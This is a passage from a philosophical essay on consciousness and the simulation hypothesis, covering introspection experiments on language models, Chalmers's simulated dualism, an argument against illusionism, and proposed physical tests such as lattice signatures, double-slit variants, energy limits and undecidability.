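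A better method is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into models while they were running. The models sometimes detected the insertion and reported it correctly, but not consistently. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to report on simple internal signals, such as the activity of one artificial neuron. With ordinary training, the models learned to use other clues that were correlated with the signal. Training on artificially altered signals reduced this reliance on other clues. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-description appeared much later in training than the behaviour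 it described, and found evidence that the two then shared an internal cause.

These experiments can show that a report depends on the state it describes, which is one of Šekrst's two conditions. But a fuel gauge also depends on the state of the tank, so this dependence alone does not show that a system has experiences. For stronger evidence, researchers would need a machine that describes experience without having learned the description from people. Susan Schneider and Ed Turner proposed a test of this kind, and Li and Zhang's proposed machine would provide another. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) recounts a version that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed to Ilya Sutskever, in which researchers would remove every mention of consciousness from a model's training text.

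Nobody has published a result from a large model trained without mentions of consciousness. A forum post, *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, estimates that training one would cost $3 million to $30 million. One person replied that they had already trained models of about 3 billion parameters and were still improving the filters, which had proved difficult. Deleting the word "consciousness" is not enough, because novels are full of people wondering, wanting and remembering. If researchers delete those passages too, the model may not understand their questions. The post suggests training a second model without some unrelated concept, and a reader proposed love. If the second model reinvented love as readily as the first reinvented consciousness, the result would be better evidence of how models fill gaps in their data than of experience.

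Suppose the experiment works, and a model trained on no text about experience outputs the claim that it can doubt everything except how things seem to it. A functionalist would take this as support for substrate independence. A dualist like Chalmers could too, since he would say that the psychophysical laws cover silicon. A dualist who thinks these laws cover only neurons would say that the model has the mechanism that makes us talk about experience, but no experience. If the model produced no such claim, all three could say that it lacked the right organization.

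Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) make this neutrality part of their method in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They set aside what consciousness is and ask only which kinds of organization go with which experiences, a question that materialists and most dualists can investigate together. Their illustrative assessments of current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which level of organization one thinks matters. They warn that this spread shows how much the answer depends on assumptions and is not a measured range of probabilities.

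Evidence for substrate independence would make pure simulation more probable, but it could affect the odds of materialism only indirectly. Suppose someone gives substrate independence a 60% chance of being true if materialism is true and a 40% chance if dualism is. Learning for certain that it is true would multiply their odds of materialism over dualism by 1.5. Someone who thought it equally probable on both views would not change those odds.

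## What mind and body would be in a simulated world

If simulated people can be conscious, what they would find by studying their own brains depends on how the simulators wrote the program. In one kind of simulation, they would have overwhelming evidence for Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the body.

### Creatures with empty heads

Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, describes a kind of simulation that artificial life researchers already build on a small scale. One program runs the environment, and others determine what each creature in it does next. Suppose the creatures evolve enough intelligence to do science. They drop stones, roll balls down slopes and work out the laws of their physics. They might then guess that the same laws govern their own behaviour. They would be wrong, because their thinking follows different rules, in a part of the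 computer they cannot observe.

Eventually an anatomist opens a skull and finds nothing inside. When a creature sees a predator and runs, no physical process connects the light entering its eyes to the movement of its legs. Its limbs move without a physical cause, though stones still obey the laws of physics. The creatures could conclude that each of them has a mind outside the physical world that receives signals from the body and sends commands back. Chalmers returns to this case in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* and points out that they would be right.

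Human anatomists, by contrast, found skulls full of neurons that seem to obey ordinary physics. Damaging these neurons impairs our thinking, whereas a blow to the creature's empty head should leave its thinking intact. We therefore don't live in a simulation of this simple design, though we could live in one whose designers also gave us brains.

Players of video games are in a position similar to the creatures'. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers imagines Descartes growing up inside Minecraft and arguing about the mind with Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who in real life asked him how an immaterial soul could move a body. The game's rules govern its blocks but not the players' decisions, so this Descartes would be right that his mind is outside the physics he observes. Elisabeth's question would also have an ordinary answer, because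 a computer connects the player to the game. To someone outside the game, the player's brain is as physical as the computer. Chalmers calls this a naturalistic form of dualism, and a materialist in the outer world could accept all of it.

### The Matrix as metaphysics

Chalmers argues that people who have always lived in a connected-mind simulation are not deceived about their tables and chairs. They are only ignorant of what these things are made of. On his account, being in a matrix amounts to three claims:

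1. Beings outside physical space and time created physical space and time and everything in them.
2. Computational processes underlie the behaviour of all particles.
3. Our minds are outside physical space and time, and exchange signals with it.

Chalmers adds to these three claims a fourth, that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world. None of the claims implies that there are no tables. Many religious believers accept the first, Edward Fredkin proposed something like the second, and Descartes believed the third. Together, the four claims describe minds connected to an artificial computation that runs the world they perceive, which is what being in a matrix means. Chalmers concludes that anyone who accepts all four should believe that we are in a matrix, and vice versa.

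This equivalence concerns what we should believe about our own situation. If our world is unsimulated and a scientist in Tucson connects a brain to a computer, that brain is in a matrix, but nobody has created physical space and our particles are not made of bits.

The third claim is a form of Cartesian dualism even though Neo's mind is an ordinary brain, because that brain is nowhere in the space he sees around him. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, imagines telling a dancer in the Matrix that her real body is in a warehouse. She might ask whether it is to the north or the south, but no direction is correct, and she could never walk there.

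### Two brains for one body

A doctor in the Matrix who opens a skull had better find a brain. Chalmers suggests that the simulators would include a simulated brain that is always in the same state as the real one outside. If the two brains start out alike, receive the same inputs and are not subject to chance, they will stay alike. The simulators could then connect them to the simulated body in several ways:

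- They could discard the outer brain's outputs and let the simulated brain move the body, which would make epiphenomenalism true of the outer mind.
- They could ignore the simulated brain's outputs and let the outer brain move the body, which would make interactionism true.
- They could combine both sets of outputs, giving each movement two causes.

The body would behave the same way in each case. Chalmers remarks that the second arrangement might even be a version of interactionism compatible with causal closure. Every arm movement would follow from the state of the simulated brain as the laws of physics predict, so physiologists would find no gap. It is less clear that closure would really be true, since the simulated brain's signals would have no effect on the arm. But physiologists inside the simulation could measure only that the signal and the movement always occur together.

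Random events would make the second arrangement easier to detect. If they led the two brains to different decisions 1% of the time, the brains would have only about a 37% chance of agreeing on a hundred decisions in a row. When they disagreed, a neurologist might see the motor cortex send a command to raise the left hand just as the patient raised the right. Healthy people's nerves do not behave like this, so if outer brains control us, something must keep them synchronized with the brains in our skulls. The simulators could do this by giving both the same random numbers.

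If a computation can have experiences, the simulated brain presumably has them too. Each body would then have two synchronized minds, and Chalmers asks which would be his. If a computation cannot have experiences, only the outer mind exists.

### Materialism inside a pure simulation

In a pure simulation with simulated brains, no inhabitant has a mind outside the simulation, so only the claims about creation and computation remain. Simulated particles make up simulated neurons, and if substrate independence is true, those neurons can support experience. An inhabitant might believe that pains depend wholly on neurons, that neurons depend wholly on particles, and that nothing lies beneath the particles. The first two beliefs could be true, and only the third would be false.

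This requires the simulated physics to determine the experiences. If experience depended on the hardware instead, and only some chips produced it, two computers could run the same program and simulate exactly the same particles, with pain in only one of the simulated worlds. Experience would then not supervene on the physics that the inhabitants know, even if the base world were entirely material. Their situation would resemble Russellian monism, because their experiences would depend on an inner nature of matter that their equations do not describe.

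Interactionism could also be true in a pure simulation, but only if experiences disturbed the computer, perhaps by changing some of its bits. Simulated neurons would then violate the simulated laws. The table shows which mind-body views are consistent with each kind of simulation. "Physical" here means physical according to the inhabitants' own science.

| Simulation | Materialism | Epiphenomenalism | Interactionism |
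|---|---|---|---|
| Separate programs for minds, empty heads | inconsistent | inconsistent | consistent, with an obvious trace |
| Outer mind that only receives signals | inconsistent | consistent, no trace | inconsistent |
| Outer mind that moves the body | inconsistent | inconsistent | consistent, with a trace if the two brains disagree |
| Pure simulation with simulated brains | consistent if simulated physics fixes experience, no trace | consistent, no trace | consistent if experience disturbs the computer, with a trace |

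The ordinary appearance of brains is strong evidence against the first row and against some versions of interactionism in the other rows. It does not help us choose between a pure simulation whose inhabitants are wholly physical and one in which an outer mind only receives signals.

### Does simulation contradict materialism?

The simulation hypothesis denies that our physics is the most basic level of reality. Whether it also denies materialism depends on what "physical" means, as in Hempel's dilemma. If materialism requires everything to consist of or depend on the things our physics describes, then living in a simulation would refute it, because our electrons would be made of states of the simulators' computer, so the computer could not be made of them. But if materialism requires only that nothing be mental at the most basic level, it could be true in a simulation whose base world contains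 only unthinking matter and what depends on it.

The second meaning seems closer to what most materialists care about. They did not abandon their view when physicists found that protons have parts, and finding bits beneath quarks need not trouble them much more, but they would have to worry about what lies beneath the bits. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers distinguishes a world where bits are fundamental from one where something else underlies them. A simulation is the second kind because a computer has to run it, but knowing the program would not tell us what the computer is made of.

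### A computer outside space

Schwitzgebel argues that the computer need not be made of matter, or even be in space. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a very simple device can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. It has a head that moves along a tape reading one symbol at a time. For each combination of symbol and current state, the device's rules specify which symbol to write, which state to enter and whether to move left or right.

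Schwitzgebel imagines an immaterial soul called Angel who does the work of a Turing machine by thinking. Whole numbers replace positions on the machine's tape, and Angel remembers a musical note for each number instead of writing a symbol. Angel's moods, from extreme sadness to extreme happiness, replace the machine's states. For example, if Angel is 23% happy and recalls an E for the current number, the rule might be to remember a G there instead, become 52% happy and move to the next number. Angel has no size or location, but could in principle run any program that a silicon computer can.

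Suppose that one such program simulates two people lying in a meadow and watching the clouds. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on the computation should accept that these people could be conscious. The meadow would appear to stretch out around them, although nothing in Angel stretches anywhere. Space would be the way their minds present reality to them, somewhat as sweetness, on one view, belongs to ice cream only because of how it tastes to us. Schwitzgebel uses the example to explain Kant's transcendental idealism, the view that space belongs to things as they appear to us and not to things as they are in themselves, which we cannot know. (Time remains real in the example, because a computation has to pass from one state to the next.)

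Schwitzgebel thinks some form of transcendental idealism might be true, though not that we probably live in Angel. His reasons for taking idealism seriously include materialism's difficulties with experience and the fact that things with very different natures could affect our senses in the same way. He also argues that if Bostrom is right that we may be simulated, we have no reason to assume that the base world is spatial. This last reason seems weak because Bostrom counts simulations run on planet-sized computers. His argument should therefore mostly support simulation in base worlds with planets, and it gives Angel almost no support.

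A computer could also be outside space without refuting materialism. Chalmers notes that physicists already consider theories in which space emerges from something non-spatial, and few people would call such a theory immaterial. Angel would refute materialism because a soul's moods and memories would be among the world's basic ingredients. Nothing in the brains of the people in the meadow would reveal this.

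### Are simulated objects real?

One objection to Schwitzgebel is that Angel might be spatial after all. To run the meadow, Angel has to track which things are next to each other and how long it takes to walk between them, and perhaps space is just that pattern of relations. Schwitzgebel replies that a transcendental idealist can define space partly by the experiences it causes in us, so that nothing is spatial independently of minds.

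Chalmers holds that space is whatever plays the role of space in our world, a view close to the one behind the objection, and he defends it against Schwitzgebel and Ney in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020). He likewise holds that particles such as photons are whatever plays their role, so if digital entities play that role in a simulation, the photons there are digital and real. Nobody has to intend the computation as a simulation, but it must be connected to experiences in the right way, so a simulated world that nobody experiences would be just a simulation.

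The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that a brain in a vat is plainly mistaken if it believes it is walking down a street. He thinks experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, such as being round, and that we attribute these properties to the things around us. The brain in the vat attributes the same properties to the digital objects it interacts with, but those objects do not have them.

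Chalmers replies that we have already accepted a similar discovery about colour. An apple looks as though a simple quality of redness covers its surface. Scientists found no such quality, only a surface that reflects light in certain ways, yet we still correctly say that apples are red. He argues that the same is true of space. We experience it as absolute and Euclidean, but relativity describes it as neither, and the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If we discovered that we were in a simulation, we would learn that space is even less like our experience of it, but most of our ordinary beliefs would remain true.

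Horgan accepts this account of colour but not of space. He thinks there are limits on what our spatial words can refer to, and that digital objects fall outside them. Chalmers finds these limits unclear. Chalmers's comparison shows that an ordinary belief can be true even when the world differs greatly from how it looks, but it doesn't show how great the difference can be. Someone could reasonably accept that curved space is still space but deny that a pattern of voltages is space.

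Christopher Peacocke imagines a world of sounds that move in two dimensions and affect each other only when they are close in pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role of a third dimension, but Peacocke denies that this makes pitch spatial. Chalmers asks us to suppose that pitch also causes our experiences of depth and always has. He thinks that if we learned this about our own world, we would say that one dimension of space is made of pitch. He admits that the case is less clear if pitch has no role in our experience.

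In *The Virtual isn't Real*, Champagne (2026) also rejects Chalmers's conclusion. He observes that the simulation hypothesis seems plausible largely because its defenders can make the imagined computer more sophisticated whenever someone raises an objection.

The dispute affects what a materialist can identify pain with in a pure simulation. If Chalmers is right, the inhabitants have real brains made of bits, and their pains may be states of those brains. If Horgan is right, they have no brains, and their pains are at best states of the computer that represents brains. A materialist could accept either description, and the inhabitants would make the same observations in both cases.

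Chalmers does not extend his argument to other people's minds, because he thinks structure is enough for a table but might not be enough for experience. His critic Helton worries that we might be in a simulation where everyone else is a zombie, since simulators could build such worlds to save computing power or avoid causing suffering. Chalmers replies that this would not make it probable that any one of us is alone. Suppose there are a million simulations with one conscious person each, and a single simulation with a billion. The single simulation then has a thousand times as many conscious people as all the others combined.

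### Grace and the argument against illusionism

*If Simulation Hypothesis is Possible, Illusionism is False* uses a connected mind to attack illusionism, the view that introspection misleads us into believing in phenomenal properties. Grace is a cognitive scientist whose experiments support illusionism. Unknown to her, she lives in a simulation and her experiences occur in a second brain outside it. This outer brain copies the one in her simulated skull and receives the same signals, but sends nothing back. Everyone else has only a simulated brain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

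1. Our world could be a simulation in which something outside it produces some people's experiences.
2. Illusionists in such a world believe that specific physical states and processes fully explain people's experiences.
3. Therefore illusionists in such a world are wrong.
4. We are not sure whether we are in a simulation.
5. Therefore illusionists are wrong.

The last step is invalid. Suppose a tossed coin is under a cup and someone says that it landed tails. They are wrong if it landed heads, and it might have, but it does not follow that they are wrong. The same reasoning would also lead to the opposite conclusion. The argument assumes that illusionists are right about people without outer brains, and we might be such people, so illusionists would be right.

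Uncertainty about simulation can only limit how confident an illusionist should be. Suppose I think there is a 1% chance that I am like Grace, and would give illusionism a 30% probability if I were sure I was not. Even if Grace's situation would certainly refute illusionism, my probability for illusionism falls only to 29.7%.

Grace's situation probably would not refute illusionism either. Her outer brain contains the same mechanism that, according to illusionists, makes ordinary people believe in phenomenal properties. If the mechanism explains that belief inside the simulation, it should explain it outside too. Step 3 therefore follows only if illusionists insist that the mechanism must be inside Grace's simulated skull. A neuroscientist would probably assume this, but it is not part of the claim that phenomenal properties are an illusion.

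A more elaborate version gives the outer brain extra parts that make Grace's colours more vivid or her sense of taste weaker. These parts receive signals from the outer brain but send none back, so they cannot change what she says or does, or any judgement the outer brain makes about its experiences. Illusionists who think the illusion consists of such judgements will deny that the extra parts make any difference to it. Saying that the colours are more vivid anyway assumes that there is more to experience than those judgements, which these illusionists deny.

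The paper offers three further arguments in case the simulation hypothesis is false. The first uses a world like Grace's that is merely conceivable, and the second uses one that we might build. These two avoid the faulty last step by treating illusionism as a claim about all suitable possible worlds, so that a single counterexample would refute it. The third uses an unsimulated world with the same two layers. It repeats the faulty step by inferring that illusionists are wrong because we can't show that we don't live in such a world. In all three, the outer system still contains the mechanism that illusionists appeal to, so none supplies a counterexample.

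Grace's situation illustrates epiphenomenalism better. Her simulated brain produces her papers and lectures, and would continue to do so if the simulators unplugged her outer brain. When she says her tooth hurts, the pain in the outer brain plays no part in causing her words. She could study her simulated brain for the rest of her life without finding any sign of the outer one.

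## Physical tests of the simulation hypothesis

Physicists have proposed testing the simulation hypothesis outside the brain, by studying cosmic rays, beams of light and the energy that computers need. The hypothesis alone predicts nothing about these, so each test also depends on an assumption about how the simulators work or what their world is like. A negative result counts only against simulations that fit that assumption.

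### A grid beneath space

Physicists already simulate tiny pieces of the world. To calculate how the strong nuclear force holds a proton together, they replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid of separate points, and use a supercomputer to work out the fields at each point. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) describes lattices a few femtometres across, with points about a tenth of a femtometre apart. A proton is nearly two femtometres across. These simulations keep growing, and the paper considers what people inside a vastly larger one would notice. It assumes that the simulators use a cubic lattice and do not correct the errors it causes.

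A cubic lattice has preferred directions, because neighbouring points are closer along the edges of the cubes than along the diagonals. In special relativity, the energy E of a massless particle depends on the size of its momentum k but not on its direction. (In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant ħ are both 1, E simply equals k.) On a lattice whose points are a distance b apart, the rule for particles such as photons becomes:

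sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

Here k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the components of the momentum along the three edge directions of a cube. If k is 1/b, the energy is 0.925/b for a particle moving along an edge and 0.950/b for one moving along the long diagonal, a difference of nearly 3%. At a hundredth of that momentum, the difference is about three parts in a million. A fine lattice would therefore be detectable only in particles of extremely high energy.

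The most energetic particles anyone has detected are cosmic rays, which are mostly atomic nuclei from space. Very few arrive with more than about 10¹¹ GeV (1 GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of one proton). Physicists had predicted a cut-off around there, because protons with more energy collide with photons left over from the Big Bang and slow down. A lattice would also impose a maximum energy, of about 1/b. Since cosmic rays do reach 10¹¹ GeV, the lattice's maximum can't be lower than that, so 1/b must be at least about 10¹¹ GeV. Dividing ħc, which is 0.197 GeV times a femtometre, by this energy converts it to a length:

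b ≲ 0.197 / 10¹¹ femtometres ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres

This maximum lattice spacing, b, is tiny, but it is still about 100 million times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect both gravity and quantum effects to matter. In 2012, the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, differed slightly from the calculated value. A lattice with 1/b of about 4 × 10⁷ GeV could have explained the difference, but cosmic rays show that any lattice of this kind must be finer.

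If the lattice rather than the photons caused the cut-off, the most energetic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. Beane and colleagues treat such a pattern as good evidence of a grid, though not conclusive, since a field that pointed in one direction throughout space could also make some directions special. A grid could also exist in an unsimulated world. Suppose someone gives simulation a probability of 20%. If they think a detectable cubic grid is equally likely in simulated and unsimulated worlds, finding one should leave them at 20%. If they think it is five times as likely in a simulation, finding one should raise their probability to 56%. One reason to think it more likely in a simulation is that a natural lattice would need many finely tuned adjustments to hide it at ordinary energies, while Beane and colleagues argue that a simulated one would not.

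Finding no pattern would tell us much less. Physicists now routinely use improved lattices that hide most of these effects, and Beane and colleagues think only the very earliest universe simulations would use unimproved ones. Bostrom adds that covering the whole observable universe with an even grid would waste an enormous amount of computing. In 2012 nobody could put all of known physics on a lattice. The weak nuclear force was one obstacle, because it distinguishes left from right and a lattice version acquires an unwanted extra symmetry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *On whether we're living in a simulation* describes progress on this problem. One approach simulates a theory with an extra dimension and recovers the desired theory on its boundary.

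One advantage of the lattice test is that observatories collect the data for other reasons. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology with a section on the simulation hypothesis, recommends planning every search so that it produces something interesting even if it finds no aliens. A survey of cosmic-ray directions meets this standard because its results are interesting whether or not we live in a simulation.

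### A world rendered only when someone looks

Video games save work by drawing only what a player can see. In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) assume that our world runs on a finite system that saves work in the same way, by calculating a result only when the information becomes available to a conscious observer. They think a variant of the double-slit experiment could reveal this.

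In the usual experiment, particles pass one at a time through a plate with two slits and land on a screen. The landings gradually form stripes, as if each particle were a wave that went through both slits. If detectors record which slit each particle used, the stripes disappear. According to standard quantum theory, the interaction between particle and detector destroys the stripes, even if nobody reads the detector. Campbell and colleagues predict instead that the stripes will disappear only if a record of the particles' paths is available when someone looks at the screen.

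Campbell and colleagues propose leaving the detectors running but unplugging the cables to the recorder. Stripes on the screen would then contradict quantum theory. Another version saves the path data and the screen data on separate flash drives. The experimenters make many pairs of drives, destroy half of the path drives at random, and only then open the screen drives. Campbell and colleagues expect to find stripes on the screen drives whose matching path drives were destroyed, while quantum theory predicts no stripes on any screen drive.

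Stripes are unlikely, given what physicists already know. When stray gas molecules bounce off particles in flight, they carry away information about the particles' paths and blur the stripes, even though nobody collects that information. Campbell and colleagues could reply that the information is still available in some sense, because the gas keeps a trace of each path. But an unplugged detector also keeps a trace, for example in the warmth of its circuits, so this reply would remove their reason to expect stripes in their own experiment.

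If the stripes did appear, physicists would have to revise quantum theory, but they would not have to conclude that we live in a simulation. An unsimulated world in which consciousness collapses superpositions, as Wigner once thought, could produce the same result. The stripes also would not point to a pure simulation. IFLScience's *Controversial physicists say they are about to test whether we're living in a simulation* quotes Campbell's view that consciousness is fundamental and not a product of the simulation, which makes us more like players whose minds are outside the game. Finding no stripes would be weak evidence against a simulation, because Campbell and colleagues also expect a good virtual reality to hide itself from its players. Simulators could do that by always giving the results that quantum theory predicts.

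Nobody seems to have published a result from Campbell's experiments. ISPR's *Former NASA scientist doing experiment to prove we live in a simulation* (2024) reported that work on the first experiment had begun at California State Polytechnic University. CUSAC, the non-profit that Campbell set up to fund the work, named Farbod Khoshnoud as the team's leader in its press release *New Quantum Experiments to Test Simulation Hypothesis and its Connection to Consciousness* (2024), which also mentioned a Canadian university that wished to remain anonymous. The team had also raised money on Kickstarter, but IFLScience could not tell which experiment it had chosen. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Thomas Warren Campbell*, the official materials still presented the programme as ongoing in April 2026.

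### How much energy a simulation needs

Bostrom estimated how much computing an advanced civilization could do. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks how much it would need, on the assumption that the simulators' physics is the same as ours. The calculation combines two limits. The first comes from the physics of black holes and gives the most information, in bits, that an object of energy E and radius R can hold:

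I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

The second is the least energy a computer at temperature T can use to erase one bit, k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza generously assumes the computer runs at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space today, and multiplies the two quantities.

| What the simulators copy | Smallest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Energy to load it (joules) |
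|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁵² |
| A coarse Earth | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

Copying the visible universe would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy it contains. Copying the Earth down to the Planck length would take as much energy as converting a globular cluster of stars into energy would release, and roughly the same amount again for each time step of the simulation.

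The coarse Earth leaves out any detail too small for our instruments to detect. Vazza sets this limit using neutrinos, which can pass through the whole planet. Detectors have recorded neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which correspond to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Loading a simulation with this much detail would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Running it is harder because a neutrino crosses one wavelength in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the computer has to update every bit more than 10³¹ times for each simulated second. The fastest computer that known physics allows is a black hole, and Vazza calculates that it could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ updates per bit per second. One simulated second would therefore take between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly one million to 100 million years. People inside the simulation would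 not notice the delay, but even at the faster rate, simulating one day would take over 100 billion years.

These figures depend heavily on how finely the simulators divide time. Vazza also tries steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest time anyone has measured directly. A simulated second then takes between 40 seconds and about three hours, although running it in real time could still require as much power as a bright quasar emits. The amounts of information are also upper limits. The Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the table's second row allows about 10²⁵ bits for each atom, far more than chemists or biologists would need. Vazza admits that some systems need much less than the limit, and that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits would describe the large-scale arrangement of galaxies. But he doubts that a faithful simulation of everything could need several orders of magnitude less information than the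 limit.

Bostrom argues that the simulators only have to make the world seem real to the people in it. They can leave out things that are very small or far away and add them when someone looks. If they make a mistake, they can edit the memories of whoever noticed it or start again from a saved copy. On this view, simulating neutrinos requires very little computing, because the simulators only have to give the detector a plausible reading when a neutrino would have arrived, without tracking it through the Earth.

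The same journal published a reply along these lines, Edge and Brown's *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2026). In their own summary, simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that Vazza's numbers are probably right for what they measure but object that the simulators have to produce experiences, not planets. A video game can show a car hitting a wall without simulating the wall's molecules. They also cite an estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. For eight billion people this comes to 80 billion bits per second, which is tiny compared with 10⁵¹ bits. But this estimate measures how fast people use information, not the computing needed to produce the right information at the right moment or to run their brains.

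Vazza anticipated this objection. If many people share a world and do experiments in it, the simulators need a consistent model of it, and he thinks this would soon become as demanding as simulating the coarse Earth. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it, and they seem right that consistency alone doesn't require such detail. The simulators must give matching results to two laboratories that measure the same thing, but they don't have to compute what happens where no one is measuring.

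Some consistent results would take a lot of computing to produce, though. In a passage that Edge and Brown quote, Bostrom made an exception for devices, such as computers, that use unseen microscopic processes to give answers we can check. If a chip finds the two prime factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, so the simulators have to find the real factors and can't make up plausible ones. The minimum computation needed to simulate us therefore rises with how much computing we do, not with how many neutrinos cross the planet.

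Vazza concedes that the result doesn't apply to simulators whose physics differs from ours. To find out what kind of physics would make the simulation feasible, Vazza used a computer to generate a million hypothetical universes in which the speed of light, the strength of gravity and four other constants varied over 20 orders of magnitude. In some of them, a low-resolution Earth could be simulated in real time with about the power of one nuclear reactor. If the laws themselves are different, Vazza thinks nobody can say anything useful about the simulators. Conscious creatures inside *Pac-Man*, for example, would measure energy in Power Pellets and never guess that gravity or a third dimension existed. In an April 2026 Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) stood by the original result as a test of the versions of the simulation hypothesis that physics can test, and repeated that it does not apply to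 simulators in entirely different universes or to a simulation of only one person's experience.

Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion without calculating energies. A computer that fits inside our universe can only simulate a universe with fewer bits than ours. If we are simulated, the simulators probably live in a larger universe than the one we see, in which case they are not our descendants. This counts against Bostrom's ancestor simulations unless the simulators save computation by simulating distant galaxies only roughly, as Bostrom expects. Aaronson finds that exception confusing but does not claim to refute it.

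### The argument from undecidability

Vazza's argument leaves room for simulators with different physics, but Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that no computer could simulate our universe at all. They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any set of axioms that a computer could list, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that never contradicts itself. Gödel proved that some true statements about numbers do not follow from those axioms. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

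1. If an algorithm could generate everything in the universe, the complete theory of physics would be a set of axioms of this kind.
2. Some truths that the theory can express do not follow from its axioms.
3. Some of those truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. Therefore nature contains something that no algorithm can produce.
5. Every computer simulation is an algorithm, so our universe is not a simulation.

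Faizal and colleagues call the extra ingredient an external truth predicate, which settles what is true without deriving it from axioms. As evidence that nature has one, they cite physical questions that no algorithm can answer in every case, such as whether a material has a gap between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest.

The problem is the inference from what nobody can prove to what nature must do. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, explains the difference with John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A laptop can still run the game, because computing the next step doesn't require answering that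 question. Some patterns may keep changing for ever even though we can't prove from our axioms that they will. The rules alone produce those changes, without an external truth predicate.

For the argument to succeed, the universe would have to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. Redden points out that nobody has found a physical process that does this. The energy gap is not an example, because the undecidable question is about infinitely large materials, and a computer with enough time and memory could calculate the gap for any finite piece.

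Aaronson had already made a separate argument in February 2024, that a larger universe with uncomputable physics could simulate ours even if our physics is uncomputable too. He was discussing Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's view, which he doubts, that an uncomputable process in our neurons gives rise to consciousness. Faizal and colleagues could reply that a machine in such a universe would not count as a computer. Their conclusion would then be true of the computers we know how to describe, but we could still be in a simulation run on another kind of machine.

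In a published reply, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) respond to a different critic, A. K. Khan, and do not discuss the Game of Life. They try to distinguish their argument from an older one by J. R. Lucas and Penrose, who held that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no fixed program can prove. A common objection to Lucas and Penrose is that human reasoning may be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Faizal and colleagues say that their own claim is about nature, which can't be inconsistent, so nature must contain truths that no algorithm produces. But our universe could be like the Game of Life, which is consistent and runs on an algorithm even though no single set of axioms of the kind Gödel's theorem covers proves every truth about it.

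Undecidability also appears on the other side of the debate. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) argues that an artificial intelligence can't compute certain facts about how a machine is simulating it unless it gets the answers from that machine. It also conjectures that the problem of proving that we live in a simulation is undecidable. Even if this is true, it concerns proof, and we could still have evidence that we live in a simulation, for example if someone turned the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in mid-air.

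### Universes that simulate each other

The physicist David Wolpert assumes, contrary to Faizal and colleagues, that a computer program could in principle reproduce any physical process we can observe. His *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) uses this assumption, known as the physical Church-Turing thesis, to define what it means for one universe to simulate another. Roughly, universe A simulates universe B if A contains a computer that can take a description of B at one time and calculate B's state at any later time. The computer may take much longer to do this than B takes to reach that state.

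On this definition, a universe can simulate itself. The proof uses the second recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which concerns programs that refer to their own text. Let Q be any computable procedure that takes a program and an input. The theorem guarantees that there is a program p such that, for every input x:

p(x) = Q(p, x)

In other words, a programmer can always write a program as if it had a complete copy of itself to work with. If Q prints the program it receives, p prints its own text. Suppose instead that Q simulates our universe, including a computer in it that runs the program Q receives. The theorem then supplies a program p that simulates our universe with p itself running on that computer. The simulation contains people exactly like us, who are running the same simulation. Wolpert concludes that we could be a simulation that we ourselves are running, and that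 it would be meaningless to ask which of the two identical groups is really us.

Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) reports that if another universe can simulate ours accurately, ours might be able to simulate that one in return, in which case neither is the higher level. A chain of simulations also doesn't have to end, because the mathematics doesn't require each level to be weaker than the one above.

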